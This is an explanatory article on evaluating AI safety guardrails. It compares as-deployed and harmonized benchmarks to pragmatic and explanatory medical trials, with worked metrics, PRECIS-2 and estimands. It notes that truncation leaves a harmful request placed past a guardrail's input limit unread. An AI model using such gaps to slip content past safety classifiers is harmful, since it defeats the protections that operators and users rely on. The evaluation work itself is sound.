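# Pragmatic and explanatory comparisons of AI safety guardrails

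## What a guardrail is and what a comparison can hold fixed

A guardrail is a classifier, with the software around it, that judges whether an input to or an output from an AI system breaks a safety policy. It does not chat or complete tasks. Companies that run chatbots and AI agents place guardrails before the main model, after it, or both. An input guardrail can stop a dangerous request before the main model uses any computing time on it, and an output guardrail can catch a harmful answer to a request that looked harmless. *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency*, by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, says a guardrail's single job is to read a piece of content and decide whether it is safe and, if not, which policy it breaks.

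Developers compare guardrails to choose one, while researchers compare them to learn which ways of building them work. A tester can run each guardrail as a customer would get it, or can first make the conditions the same for all of them to compare the models inside on equal terms. The two kinds of test can rank the same guardrails differently.

### One message, step by step

NVIDIA publishes a small guardrail model that anyone can download. The model's documentation page, *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Model* (2026), includes sample code for checking a photograph together with the question "How can I steal money from here?"

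The software begins by putting the question into a template, a fixed frame of text. *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Moderator* (Singh, Doshi and colleagues, 2026) describes a template that joins the user's text and image, any reply from the assistant, and any custom policy from the developer into one sequence. The sequence also includes two switches, one that makes the model write out some reasoning before its verdict and one that makes it list the categories of harm. A tokenizer then cuts the text into tokens, short pieces that the model handles as numbers.

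Every guardrail has a limit on how many tokens it can take. NVIDIA gives a limit of 128K for Nemotron 3.5, but the hosting company Featherless offers the same model with a limit of 32k (*Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety*, 2026). NVIDIA gives a limit of 8K for an earlier guardrail (*llama-3_1-nemotron-safety-guard-8b-v3*, 2025). So the limit depends partly on the model and partly on whoever runs it. When an input is too long, the software can return an error, cut the input at the limit (truncation), or split it into pieces, classify each piece and combine the results (chunking). Truncation leaves any harmful request past the limit unread.

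Next the model computes a score. Some guardrails end in a classification head, a last layer that puts out one number, followed by a sigmoid function, which squeezes that number into the range from 0 to 1. *Beyond Red-Teaming* (2026) uses guardrails of this design. Nemotron 3.5 is a language model, and it writes its verdict as text. A score lies underneath the text all the same, because a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token. At the point where the verdict begins, anyone who has the model can calculate

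score = P(unsafe) / (P(unsafe) + P(safe)).

*GuardReasoner-Omni* (2026) describes Alibaba's YuFeng-XGuard as taking its initial decision from the first token of the output, with confidence scores that the user can configure.

A threshold turns the score into a verdict. NVIDIA's basic sample code contains no threshold, but it always picks the most likely next token, so the guardrail flags a message when "unsafe" is more likely than "safe". This is in effect a threshold of 0.5.

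The output is text, and a parser has to turn it into a flag that other software can use. For the question about stealing money, the expected output labels the user's message unsafe, names the category "Illegal Activity", and labels the assistant's reply safe because it declines to help. Parsing is harder when the model writes out its reasoning. In another of NVIDIA's samples, a user asks about supplements for lowering cholesterol and there is no reply to judge, but the reasoning includes a draft line rating the reply as safe. The final answer omits that line, but a parser that took the first matching line would record a rating for a reply that does not exist. The same sample raises the limit on output length from 100 tokens to 500. If the limit were too low, the output would end before the label.

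The last part of a guardrail is the action taken when content is flagged. OpenAI leaves this to the developer. The guide to its moderation service says developers may filter the content, send it to a human reviewer or act against the account, and it advises against blocking content automatically based on its scores. By contrast, the sample code in NVIDIA's *OpenAI Moderations API* refuses to respond and stops if OpenAI's service flags a message. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, handles more of this step itself. Developers who call Claude from their own software receive a refusal when a safety classifier declines a request, and Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* explains how they can have another model retry it. In the consumer apps, this rerouting is on by default. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, a less capable model answers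 most flagged requests and the user sees a notice of the switch, but attempts to extract the model's internal reasoning are blocked outright.

### Open weights, hosted services and written policies

Nemotron 3.5 is an open-weight guardrail, meaning NVIDIA publishes the trained parameters (the weights) and anyone with suitable hardware can run them. OpenAI's moderation service is a hosted API (application programming interface). The model stays on OpenAI's servers, and customers send in content and get back an overall flag, plus a flag and a score between 0 and 1 for each of thirteen categories of harm.

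Guardrails also differ in how they receive the policy. OpenAI explains in *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) that developers of traditional classifiers label thousands of examples under a policy and train the classifier on the labels. The policy text is never part of the classifier's input, so the classifier has to infer the rules from the examples, and developers have to retrain it to change the rules. The gpt-oss-safeguard models take a written policy at run time along with the content, so a developer can revise the policy by editing a document. *Llama Guard* (2023) was an early step in this direction because it put its harm categories and their descriptions in the prompt.

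These types overlap. The gpt-oss-safeguard models have open weights too, and Nemotron 3.5 has a built-in list of harms but also accepts a custom policy.

### What a tester can change

A guardrail consists of a trained model and a wrapper, which is everything else: the prompt template, input limit, chunking, threshold, output parser and API. The same model can be used in several wrappers. For example, Mozilla.ai maintains a software library that gives many guardrails a common interface, and its page *OpenAI Moderation* describes a wrapper around OpenAI's service. This wrapper rejects content if OpenAI flags it or if the highest category score is above a threshold, which is 0.5 by default. Developers can change the threshold to make the wrapper stricter than OpenAI's own flag, but not more lenient. Tests of the wrapper therefore evaluate a slightly different guardrail from the one OpenAI serves.

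How much of this a tester can get at depends on whether the weights are open.

| Part | Open-weight guardrail | Hosted API |
|---|---|---|
| Trained model | Tester can inspect it and keep one version | Provider keeps it and may replace it |
| Prompt template | Tester can change it | Hidden |
| Input limit and chunking | Tester can change both, up to the model's own maximum | Provider sets the limit; tester can only shorten or split inputs before sending them |
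| Policy | Tester can rewrite it if the model takes one at run time; otherwise it is in the weights | Provider sets it, unless the service accepts a custom one |
| Reasoning and output length | Tester can change them | Hidden, unless the provider offers a setting |
| Score | Tester can calculate it | Visible only if the provider returns it |
| Threshold | Tester can set it | Provider's own cutoff may be hidden; tester can apply another to any scores that come back |
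| Parser | Tester can write a new one | Provider returns finished fields |
| Action | Tester chooses | Developer chooses, unless the provider blocks or reroutes first |

The middle column may cover more than it seems to. The gpt-oss-safeguard models, for instance, run at low, medium or high reasoning effort (OpenAI, *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b*, 2025), so a single set of weights gives three guardrails even with the same policy.

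For the hosted column, OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) describes the categories, the outputs and, in general terms, the training data. It does not specify a template, a limit on text length or the cutoff for the overall flag. OpenAI also plans to keep upgrading the underlying model and warns that developers who rely on the scores may have to recalibrate. A tester can avoid these changes by requesting a dated version of the model.

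Anthropic's consumer safeguards are harder to hold fixed. Anthropic says that its work on reducing mistaken blocks includes factoring in signals of how much it trusts an account. If those signals affect individual verdicts, a tester and another user could get different answers to the same message, and the tester would have no way of knowing. Safeguards can also differ depending on where Claude is bought. Google Cloud's *Safety classifiers for Claude in Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform* describes an extra classifier for images of child sexual abuse, which Google runs on top of the filters Anthropic ships with Claude.

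Outside testers used to have even less information about guardrails. According to Mozilla.ai's *From Evaluation to Guardrails*, guardrails were once proprietary, and the public knew them only through unexplained refusals. The paper says open models and written policies made independent evaluation possible.

### Counting right and wrong verdicts

Suppose a guardrail checks 1,000 messages, of which 100 are unsafe.

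| | Unsafe messages | Safe messages | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guardrail flags | 80 | 45 | 125 |
| Guardrail lets through | 20 | 855 | 875 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity, which many papers call recall, is the share of unsafe items that the guardrail flags. Here it is 80/100, or 80%. Specificity is the share of safe items that it lets through, here 855/900, or 95%. The false positive rate is the remaining 5%.

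Positive predictive value, or precision, is the share of flagged items that are in fact unsafe. Here it is 80/125, or 64%, so roughly one alarm in three is false. F1 combines precision and sensitivity into one number, their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × precision × sensitivity / (precision + sensitivity) = 2 × 0.64 × 0.80 / 1.44 ≈ 0.71.

Sensitivity looks only at the unsafe column and specificity only at the safe one. Precision mixes the two, so it changes with the share of unsafe items in the traffic (the prevalence):

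precision = sensitivity × prevalence / (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)).

If only 1% of messages are unsafe, the same guardrail, still flagging 80% of unsafe messages and passing 95% of safe ones, has a precision of about 14%, so about six in seven of its alarms are false.

F1 has the same problem, which affects how benchmark tables should be read. Artificial Analysis uses three public datasets, including XSTest, where 200 of 450 prompts are unsafe, and ToxicChat, where roughly 7% are toxic. A guardrail with 80% sensitivity and 95% specificity on both would get an F1 of about 0.86 on XSTest and 0.65 on ToxicChat, only because the datasets contain different shares of harmful prompts.

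The results also depend on the unit of counting. *DreamGuard* (2026) applies these formulas to whole runs of an AI agent, a system that carries out a task in many steps. For guardrails that give plain safe-or-unsafe verdicts, it counts a run as flagged if the guardrail flags anything in it. A longer run therefore gives such a guardrail more chances to raise an alarm, rightly or wrongly.

### The product or the model inside it

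In an as-deployed comparison, each guardrail runs with the wrapper its users would get. In a harmonized comparison, the tester standardizes chosen parts of the wrapper across guardrails so that they can trace the remaining differences to the models. This distinction resembles the one medical researchers draw between pragmatic and explanatory trials.

Suppose two guardrails, one with an input limit of 8K tokens and the other with a limit of 128K, are tested on documents of 20K tokens each. In an as-deployed test, whatever the first guardrail misses beyond its limit counts against it, as it would for a customer. In a harmonized test, the tester might split every document into 8K pieces for both guardrails, so that the difference in limits doesn't affect the result. The two testers can both work without error and still disagree about which guardrail is better, because one is testing the product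 and the other is testing the model inside it.

Few tests are purely pragmatic or purely explanatory, because a tester can equalize some parts of the wrapper and leave others alone. Artificial Analysis, which worked in partnership with NVIDIA and included NVIDIA's models, gave every guardrail the same 7,232 prompts, turned off random sampling wherever the guardrail allowed it, and converted all answers to safe or unsafe. Otherwise it ran each model the way the model's developers document, which makes the test closer to an as-deployed comparison. But some guardrails come without a policy, so Artificial Analysis had to write one for them. It gave the gpt-oss-safeguard models a full page with definitions and worked examples. It gave ShieldGemma, a Google model, two sentences, which covered more kinds of harm than the four Google advertises for it. It is debatable whether the page and the two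 sentences count as the same policy.

Other tests hold different things fixed. *UniGuard* (2026) converts every guardrail's labels to safe or unsafe but runs each model with the decoding settings its developers recommend, such as temperature (the amount of randomness in the output). *ExpGuard* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compares hosted services from OpenAI and Microsoft with open-weight models on the same test items and metric, but the hosted services keep the categories their providers chose. *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (2026) plugs every guardrail into the same agent, of the kind that controls a robot, and describes the conditions as identical. This means that the agent and the instructions around the guardrail are the same, not that the guardrails share a policy or threshold.

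Mozilla.ai's *Benchmarks & Model Cards* treats two scores as comparable only if they share the same dataset version, label mapping, metric, method of setting the threshold and testing software. This rules out ranking an F1 at a threshold of 0.5 against an F1 at each model's best threshold. But the rule does not list the policy or the input limit separately, so two scores could meet all five conditions and still come from guardrails that applied different rules to different amounts of text.

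Testers cannot remove some differences between guardrails. When a classifier has learned its policy from labels, the policy is part of the model, so changing it requires retraining. Even a template can be hard to replace fairly. Singh and colleagues trained Nemotron 3.5 on examples that contained its switches, so a neutral template would differ from the format the model learned. A guardrail that does not accept images cannot be tested on them, so Singh and colleagues vary the comparison guardrails by ability, using the strongest set that applies to each.

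## Pragmatic and explanatory trials in medicine

Medical researchers have argued about a similar choice since the 1960s. Their standard way of comparing treatments is the randomized controlled trial, which assigns treatments at random so that the groups are otherwise alike on average. But researchers must still define what counts as the treatment. In *Explanatory and pragmatic attitudes in therapeutic trials* (1967), the French statisticians Schwartz and Lellouch argued that researchers often left this unclear because they had not decided what their trial was for.

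Researchers use an explanatory trial to find out whether a treatment has a particular effect. A pragmatic trial helps decide which of two treatments doctors should prefer. Schwartz and Lellouch argued that these purposes call for different designs, using an imaginary cancer drug as an example.

### The radiosensitizer example

Suppose doctors treat a cancer with radiotherapy, and a new drug may make patients more sensitive to the radiation. Patients have to take the drug for 30 days before radiotherapy begins. To compare radiotherapy alone with the drug followed by radiotherapy, researchers have to decide when the control group should start radiotherapy.

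In the explanatory design, the control group also waits 30 days before radiotherapy, so the drug is the only difference between the groups. In the pragmatic design, the control group starts radiotherapy at once, because a doctor who has decided against the drug has no reason to wait. The groups then differ in both the drug and the delay. Schwartz and Lellouch accept this because anyone who takes the drug has to accept the delay as well, which makes the delay part of the treatment.

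Some invented numbers show how far apart the answers can be.

| Arm | Treatment | Patients who respond |
|---|---|---|
| A | Drug for 30 days, then radiotherapy | 57% |
| B | 30-day wait, then radiotherapy | 50% |
| C | Radiotherapy at once | 60% |

The explanatory trial compares A with B and finds that the drug raises the response rate by 7 points. The pragmatic trial compares A with C and finds that patients on the drug do 3 points worse. Both results are correct. The drug works, and patients are better off without it. The two results are connected by the cost of waiting:

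A − C = (A − B) + (B − C), or −3 = 7 − 10.

A trial with two arms measures only one of these differences. Researchers who see only the −3 can't tell whether the drug is useless or helps but the delay does more harm, and those who see only the 7 can't tell whether the benefit makes up for the delay. Recruiting more patients would only make the estimate of the same difference more precise. A trial with all three arms measures both differences, but it needs more patients, and those in arm B would wait a month for cancer treatment and get nothing in return.

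Sometimes a trial with two arms can answer both the scientific and the practical question. According to Schwartz and Lellouch, the explanatory design always answers the scientific question but answers the practical one only for some results, and the reverse is true of the pragmatic design. Zvonareva, in *The Pragmatic Turn in Clinical Research*, illustrates the explanatory case with a drug given before radiotherapy. If the drug group does no better than the control group, the drug adds nothing, so there is no reason to delay radiotherapy for it. If the drug group does better, the practical question stays open, because the control group probably received radiotherapy at the wrong time.

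The pragmatic comparison works the other way round. If A beats C in spite of the delay, the drug must have an effect. If A doesn't beat C, the drug may or may not have one. The inferences from both comparisons assume that waiting doesn't itself help patients. If it did, A could beat C even with an inert drug.

Cancer surgeons who test treatments given before an operation must choose whether to make the wait for surgery equal in both groups. In trials of short and long courses of radiotherapy, some researchers made the delay equal, while others operated as soon as the short course ended. Trials of exercise and other preparation before joint surgery often avoid this choice by recruiting from long waiting lists. Everyone on the list waits anyway, so an equal wait is also ordinary practice, and the pragmatic and explanatory designs are the same.

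Placebos raise the same issue. Suppose researchers compare an antibiotic taken twice a day with the same antibiotic taken four times a day. Patients may forget fewer doses on the twice-a-day schedule. If the twice-a-day group also takes two dummy pills a day, both groups follow the same schedule, and the trial isolates the effect of steadier drug levels. Without the dummy pills, the trial shows which prescription works better when the effect of forgotten doses is included.

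The issue is much older than the randomized trial. In 1781 Franz Mesmer, who said he healed people by "animal magnetism", proposed comparing his patients with similar patients under ordinary doctors. The patients would have known which treatment they were getting, so any benefit from believing in Mesmer would have counted in his favor. To find out whether the magnetism existed, a French royal commission ran blinded tests, in which people did not know whether they were being magnetized, and found no evidence for it.

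### Optimal conditions and equal conditions

Schwartz and Lellouch drew two distinctions that are easy to confuse. Researchers can give both treatments under equal conditions or give each under the conditions that suit it best. They can also run the trial under laboratory conditions, with procedures too intensive for everyday care, or under the normal conditions of a clinic. Zvonareva explains that Schwartz and Lellouch saw the difference between laboratory and normal conditions as a matter of degree, which would shrink if clinics improved. But they called equal and optimal conditions "totally opposed concepts". In the radiosensitizer trial, for example, the control group either waits for radiotherapy, to match the other group, or starts it immediately.

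In an explanatory trial, researchers decide on the treatments first and then select suitable patients, preferably ones who are much alike. In a pragmatic trial, they start with the patients to whom they want to apply the results and define the treatments loosely enough to fit those patients. The outcomes also differ. Armitage (1998), in *Attitudes in Clinical Trials*, gives tumor regression and biochemical changes as explanatory outcomes, and survival, symptom relief and the ability to function as pragmatic ones.

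Schwartz and Lellouch also wanted different statistics for the two kinds of trial. Explanatory researchers guard against declaring a difference that doesn't exist (a type I error) and against missing one that does (a type II error). In a pragmatic trial, the aim is to choose between two treatments. If they are equally good after accounting for side effects and cost, choosing either one does no harm. The mistake to avoid is choosing the worse treatment, which Schwartz and Lellouch called an error of the third kind. On this view, researchers can pick whichever treatment did better in the trial, without a significance test.

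Picking the better of two treatments takes fewer patients than detecting a difference between them. For an outcome measured on a continuous scale, the number needed to detect a given difference with a two-sided 5% significance level and 80% power is proportional to (1.96 + 0.84)², or about 7.8. To keep the chance of picking the worse treatment at 5% when the true difference is that large, the number is proportional to 1.645², or about 2.7, which is roughly a third as many patients.

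The idea never became popular. Armitage thinks it oversimplifies, because doctors rarely change treatments right after one trial, especially when the difference is not statistically significant. They want to know how strong the evidence is as well as which treatment did better.

### From two kinds of trial to a continuum

Zvonareva finds that other authors cited the 1967 paper only seven times in its first ten years, but more than 1,200 times by 2019. The paper drew little interest in the early decades, when many statisticians regarded treatment decisions as someone else's responsibility and the reformers promoting randomized trials wanted a simple message. Interest grew in the late 1990s, as patient groups demanded a say in research and health-care managers had to decide which treatments to pay for.

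By then the division between the two kinds of trial was becoming less sharp. Armitage thought it more realistic to say that both attitudes coexist and compete within a trial, since researchers would like to learn about biology and treatment strategy at once. Schwartz and Lellouch had conceded something similar, writing that most real problems contain both explanatory and pragmatic elements.

It was unclear which attitude was more common. Armitage judged that practice leaned very heavily towards the pragmatic, because ethics and cost rule out all but very small trials of treatments that no doctor would use. Borgerson (2013) wrote that most phase III trials, the large trials late in a drug's development, are explanatory because they test treatments under ideal conditions. The two may have been judging different features of trials. A trial can compare two treatments that doctors might prescribe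 and still recruit only cooperative patients at the best hospitals, so a single label for the whole trial would hide that it is pragmatic in one respect and explanatory in another.

A group of 25 trialists and methodologists therefore developed PRECIS (Pragmatic-Explanatory Continuum Indicator Summary), a tool for rating the features separately. They published it in 2009 with ten features, or domains, but no rating scale. Loudon, Treweek and colleagues revised it in *The PRECIS-2 tool* (2015), with help from more than 80 trialists, clinicians and policymakers. PRECIS-2 has nine domains, each scored from 1 (very explanatory) to 5 (very pragmatic).

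| Domain | What the designers consider |
|---|---|
| Eligibility | How closely participants resemble the patients who would get the treatment in usual care |
| Recruitment | How much extra effort goes into finding participants |
| Setting | How far the trial's locations differ from those of usual care |
| Organisation | How far staff expertise and resources differ from those of usual care |
| Flexibility (delivery) | How much freedom staff have in giving the treatment |
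| Flexibility (adherence) | How much pressure there is on participants to keep to the treatment |
| Follow-up | How much more closely staff measure and follow participants than usual |
| Primary outcome | How directly the main outcome matters to participants |
| Primary analysis | How much of the data the main analysis includes |

Designers first decide which question they want to answer, then score each domain and mark the scores on a wheel with nine spokes. If the scores don't suit the question, they change the design. An explanatory trial should have low scores, so a low score is not a fault.

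One example is a trial of drugs for Bell's palsy, a weakness of the facial nerve. Loudon and colleagues give it a 2 for eligibility. General practitioners usually diagnose the condition, but in the trial a senior hospital specialist had to confirm that each patient was eligible. The trial also excluded people with various other conditions, such as uncontrolled diabetes.

*The PRECIS-2 tool has good interrater reliability and reasonable discriminant validity* (Loudon, Zwarenstein and colleagues, 2017) measured how well 19 experienced researchers agreed when each scored up to 15 trial protocols. It used the intraclass correlation coefficient, which is near 1 when most of the variation in scores comes from real differences between trials and near 0 when it comes from the raters and chance. For the ten protocols that twelve raters scored, seven of the nine domains had coefficients above 0.65,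 with eligibility highest at 0.89. The other two were recruitment at 0.60 and adherence at 0.57. With seven raters and all 15 protocols, adherence fell to 0.24 and primary outcome to 0.44.

These coefficients appear to describe a panel's average score, because one of the confidence intervals for seven raters extends down to −0.54, below the minimum possible for a single-rater coefficient. The standard Spearman–Brown formula converts a coefficient of 0.89 for the average of twelve raters to about 0.40 for one rater, and 0.60 to about 0.11. A panel's average score may therefore be fairly reliable even when one rater's score is not.

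Loudon and colleagues also tested whether the scores distinguished pragmatic trials from explanatory ones. Two members of the team sorted the 15 trials into "more pragmatic" and "more explanatory", agreeing on 12 before they discussed the rest. The team then calculated how well each domain predicted the sorting, on a measure where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Primary outcome predicted it best (0.75) and organisation worst (0.57). All nine confidence intervals include 0.5, so 15 trials were too few to support the abstract's claim that every domain did better than chance. The test was hard because the raters knew less than a team designing its own trial would, since they were scoring other people's trials from protocols that sometimes left out what they needed.

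*The importance of decision intent within descriptions of pragmatic trials* argues against classifying finished trials as pragmatic or explanatory by their design scores alone, because the researchers' intent also matters.

Zvonareva's more fundamental objection is that PRECIS changed the purpose of a pragmatic trial from choosing between two treatments, as Schwartz and Lellouch intended, to finding out whether a treatment works under usual conditions. In the radiosensitizer example, the key difference between the two designs is when the control group starts radiotherapy, but PRECIS-2 has no domain for this. Loudon and colleagues assume that one arm of the trial is usual care and advise scoring the arms separately if it isn't. Two trials could therefore have similar scores on the PRECIS-2 wheel but answer different questions.

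### Patients who stop treatment

In almost every trial, some patients stop taking the drug, switch to another or miss doses. Schwartz and Lellouch would have kept these patients in the results of a pragmatic trial, because patients in ordinary care stop treatment too. They would have left such patients out of the results of an explanatory trial, on the grounds that the treatment did not suit them.

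Analyzing every participant in the assigned group, whatever happened afterwards, is now called intention-to-treat analysis. Armitage's main arguments for it are that it preserves the benefit of randomization, since the full groups were alike at the start, and that it compares treatment strategies as doctors and patients really follow them. A per-protocol analysis includes only the patients who kept to the treatment. It loses the protection of randomization, because the patients who give up one treatment may be sicker than those who give up the other.

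The results submitted to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) from a trial of the drug Anturane after heart attacks left out some of the patients. When a statistician put them back at the FDA's request, the drug's benefit was no longer statistically significant. Researchers now normally use intention-to-treat for the main analysis, even in explanatory trials.

The method has weaknesses. Armitage points out that patients in a trial may skip their drugs more or less often than patients outside it, so the trial may not resemble routine practice. Patients who never take a drug also dilute its measured effect.

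Statisticians can correct for this dilution under certain assumptions, and the simplest model Armitage describes uses only arithmetic. Suppose 80% of the drug group take the drug and 70% of them recover. Of the 20% who don't, 40% recover, so 64% of the whole drug group recover. In the control group, 52% recover, so the intention-to-treat effect is 64 − 52 = 12 percentage points. Comparing only the patients who took the drug with the whole control group would give 18 points, but that comparison is unfair because the control group includes people who would not have taken the drug either.

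Because of randomization, such people should also make up about 20% of the control group. If 40% of them recover there too, the recovery rate among the other 80% must be (52 − 0.2 × 40) / 0.8 = 55%. The effect of the drug on people who take it is then 70 − 55 = 15 points. The calculation assumes that people who refuse the drug do equally well in either group. Armitage finds this plausible for survival but less so for symptoms, which can depend on what patients believe about their treatment.

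### Estimands and intercurrent events

Whether 12 or 15 points is the right answer depends on the question. In 2019 the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), in which drug regulators and the pharmaceutical industry agree on common standards, adopted a guideline, E9(R1), for stating the question in advance. Under the guideline, researchers define the estimand, which is the quantity a trial sets out to estimate, by specifying the treatments, the patients, the outcome, the summary measure (such as a difference in averages) and how they will deal with intercurrent events. These are events after treatment begins that affect the outcome or its meaning, such as stopping the drug or taking an additional one.

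Under the treatment policy strategy, researchers count the outcome whether or not an intercurrent event occurs. Under the hypothetical strategy, they estimate what the outcome would have been without the event. In an invented trial comparing a new diabetes drug with a placebo, doctors may prescribe a second, "rescue" drug to patients whose blood sugar stays too high. The new drug lowers a measure of blood sugar by 1.0 point, the placebo lowers it by 0.2, and the rescue drug lowers it by a further 0.8 for anyone who takes it. In the new-drug group, 10% of patients need the rescue drug, compared with 40% in the placebo group.

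| | New drug | Placebo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment policy: count the outcome with any rescue drug | 1.08 | 0.52 | 0.56 |
| Hypothetical: estimate the outcome had nobody taken rescue | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.80 |

The treatment policy result is what a health service can expect if it starts patients on the new drug and lets doctors add the rescue drug as they did in the trial. If doctors elsewhere prescribe the rescue drug less readily, the difference there will be larger. The hypothetical result is closer to the effect of the new drug alone, but nobody observed how the rescued patients would have fared without rescue. Researchers have to estimate that with a model, and they can't fully test its assumptions against the data.

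The treatment policy strategy requires researchers to keep everyone in their assigned group and to continue measuring patients after they stop the drug. It can't handle deaths when the outcome is something like blood sugar, which can't be measured after a patient dies. The guideline describes three other strategies. One makes the event part of the outcome, for example by counting any patient who needs rescue as a treatment failure.

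Researchers can choose a different strategy for each kind of event, and one trial can supply both estimates in the table. The radiosensitizer's delay is harder to deal with because every patient who takes the drug waits 30 days by design, which makes the delay part of the treatment as defined. No reanalysis of the pragmatic trial could separate the drug's effect from the delay's without outside evidence.

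### The case against pragmatic trials

Some physicians object that pragmatic trials are no better than explanatory ones at finding a treatment's true effect, because there is no single true effect. The effect depends on who the patients are and how well their clinics treat them. A trial in ordinary clinics measures the effect in those clinics, and doctors elsewhere still have to judge whether it applies to their own patients.

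A null result (no difference between groups) is especially hard to interpret in a pragmatic trial. The treatment may not work, doctors may have misdiagnosed some patients, or patients may have skipped doses. A null result from a large explanatory trial is more informative, because a treatment that fails under the most favorable conditions would probably help little under any others.

Positive results can also mislead. A trial that admits almost everyone may show an average benefit even if many participants gain nothing, such as frail patients who already take several drugs and would be better off without another. The critics also worry that if a treatment needing careful delivery fails in badly equipped clinics, the trial could be used as an excuse not to improve the clinics.

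Defenders of pragmatic trials reply that this problem is worse in explanatory trials. Borgerson argues that tests under ideal conditions are a poor guide to decisions in most clinics and that pragmatic trials are often a better one. The critics accept that applying explanatory results to individual patients takes careful judgment.

The objection about null results also matters less to someone who has to decide now. If a health service wants to know whether to pay for a drug for use in its own clinics, a null result from a large trial in those clinics is a useful answer, whatever the cause. The answer may change if the clinics improve. If an explanatory trial has already shown that the drug can work, the null result suggests that the cause lies in the patients or in how the clinics delivered the drug. The objection is strongest for a treatment that nobody has yet shown to work.

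Researchers can also study how a treatment works within a pragmatic trial. The LIPID trial of a cholesterol-lowering drug randomized 9,000 patients, and researchers also measured the thickening of a neck artery in about 400 of them. The full trial showed whether patients did better on the drug, while the artery measurements gave some evidence of how it worked.

The worry about poor clinics applies more to the modern idea of a pragmatic trial than to the original one. Schwartz and Lellouch wanted each treatment to have the timing, dose and supporting care that suited it best, which allows a demanding treatment to be delivered well. But they also wanted pragmatic trials to follow normal clinical practice, so the worry still partly applies to their version.

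### The delay and the input limit

Truncation in a guardrail resembles the 30-day delay in the cancer trial, because each comes with the thing being tested. The earlier pair of guardrails had limits of 8K and 128K tokens. In an as-deployed comparison, the second guardrail reads each document in full, which is like starting the control group's radiotherapy at once. In a harmonized comparison, the tester can cut off both guardrails' input at 8K tokens, which is like making the control group wait. Chunking, the other way to harmonize the two, has no counterpart in the cancer trial, because nobody can give the drug for 30 days without delaying the radiotherapy.

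## The case for comparing guardrails as deployed

The main argument for testing guardrails as deployed is that a guardrail protects people only if every step works: the software has to pass the harmful text to the model, the model has to score it as unsafe, the score has to cross the threshold, and the parser has to read the verdict. A company that buys the guardrail with the 8K limit will run it with the limit in place. If a user pastes in a 20K-token document with a request for bomb-making instructions on the last page, the model won't receive that page, so the guardrail will miss a request the model would have recognized. A tester who repairs one of these steps for every guardrail may therefore measure more protection than users will get.

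The argument is strongest for hosted services, because customers can't change most of the wrapper. If a provider lifted an input limit for a researcher, the researcher would be testing a product that customers can't buy. The argument is weaker for open-weight guardrails, because their users can change the wrapper. A harmonized test with chunking might then measure the setup a careful user would run.

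Chatbot tests also show how much the parts around a model can matter. MLCommons, an industry consortium that runs AI benchmarks, graded Mistral Large "Fair" when it used the model through the API and "Good" when it also moderated the model's outputs. MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* lists the same improvement for the smaller Ministral 8B.

A buyer choosing between guardrails is like Schwartz and Lellouch's pragmatic researcher, who has to choose one of two treatments and mainly wants to avoid the worse one. To do that, the buyer only needs to know which guardrail does better, even if nobody knows why.

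### The Artificial Analysis benchmark

The benchmark that Artificial Analysis ran in partnership with NVIDIA is a detailed example of this approach. Its 7,232 prompts come from three public datasets. WildGuardTest, from the Allen Institute for AI, supplied 1,699 prompts, some synthetic and some written by people. ToxicChat supplied 5,083 prompts that real users typed into a public demo of the chatbot Vicuna. The other 450 are from XSTest, which has 250 safe prompts containing words that often appear in unsafe requests, and 200 unsafe prompts. Artificial Analysis tested only how guardrails judge users' prompts, not how they screen a chatbot's answers.

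Because the testers followed each developer's documentation, the amount of text they had to supply themselves varied a lot.

| Configuration | Models | What the testers supplied |
|---|---|---|
| Native | Qwen3Guard, Llama Guard 3 and 4, Nemotron 3 and 3.5 Content Safety, OpenAI's omni-moderation | Only the prompt to be judged |
| Developer's template | Llama 3.1 Nemotron Safety Guard, Nemotron Content Safety Reasoning, WildGuard | The prompt, inserted into a published template |
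| Policy supplied by the user | gpt-oss-safeguard (two sizes), IBM's Granite Guardian, ShieldGemma | The prompt and a policy the testers wrote |
| Testers' own instruction | gpt-oss-20B and gpt-oss-120B | The prompt and a short instruction to act as a classifier |

The last two models are general-purpose language models from OpenAI, which Artificial Analysis included as an exploratory baseline. Where a guardrail has optional modes, such as reasoning before the verdict, the testers ran each mode separately. This avoids guessing which one customers prefer.

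NVIDIA's involvement is a reason for some caution. All of its models are in the first two groups, so the testers' wording could not affect their results, while several competitors depended on policies the testers wrote. Artificial Analysis says it did the analysis independently, and it published every prompt. Anyone who suspects a competitor got a poor policy can rerun that model with a better one.

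The headline score is the average of a guardrail's F1 on the three datasets. They are weighted equally so that ToxicChat, which makes up 70% of the prompts, doesn't dominate. But this means the 450 XSTest prompts count as much as the 5,083 from ToxicChat, so a guardrail that flags harmless prompts because they contain alarming words loses far more in this average than it would in ordinary chatbot traffic. The guardrails are close to what customers run, but the mixture of prompts is unlike ordinary traffic, as if a medical trial gave treatments the way ordinary doctors do, but to unusual patients.

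F1 also hides which kind of error a guardrail makes. Suppose two guardrails produce these invented results on XSTest:

| | Unsafe prompts flagged (of 200) | Safe prompts flagged (of 250) | Sensitivity | Specificity | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guardrail A | 190 | 43 | 95% | 83% | 0.88 |
| Guardrail B | 160 | 5 | 80% | 98% | 0.88 |

The scores are equal, but few buyers would see the two as interchangeable. Artificial Analysis therefore reports sensitivity and specificity separately, and suggests favoring sensitivity for uses like child safety and specificity for uses like consumer chat. *Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models*, which covers 14 guardrails and 79,331 samples, instead treats sensitivity as the critical measure, arguing that missing harmful content is riskier than a false alarm. The best guardrail in that test had a sensitivity of 83.97%. Someone who ranks by sensitivity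 alone will always prefer A, even for a creative-writing app whose users would leave if it kept blocking their stories.

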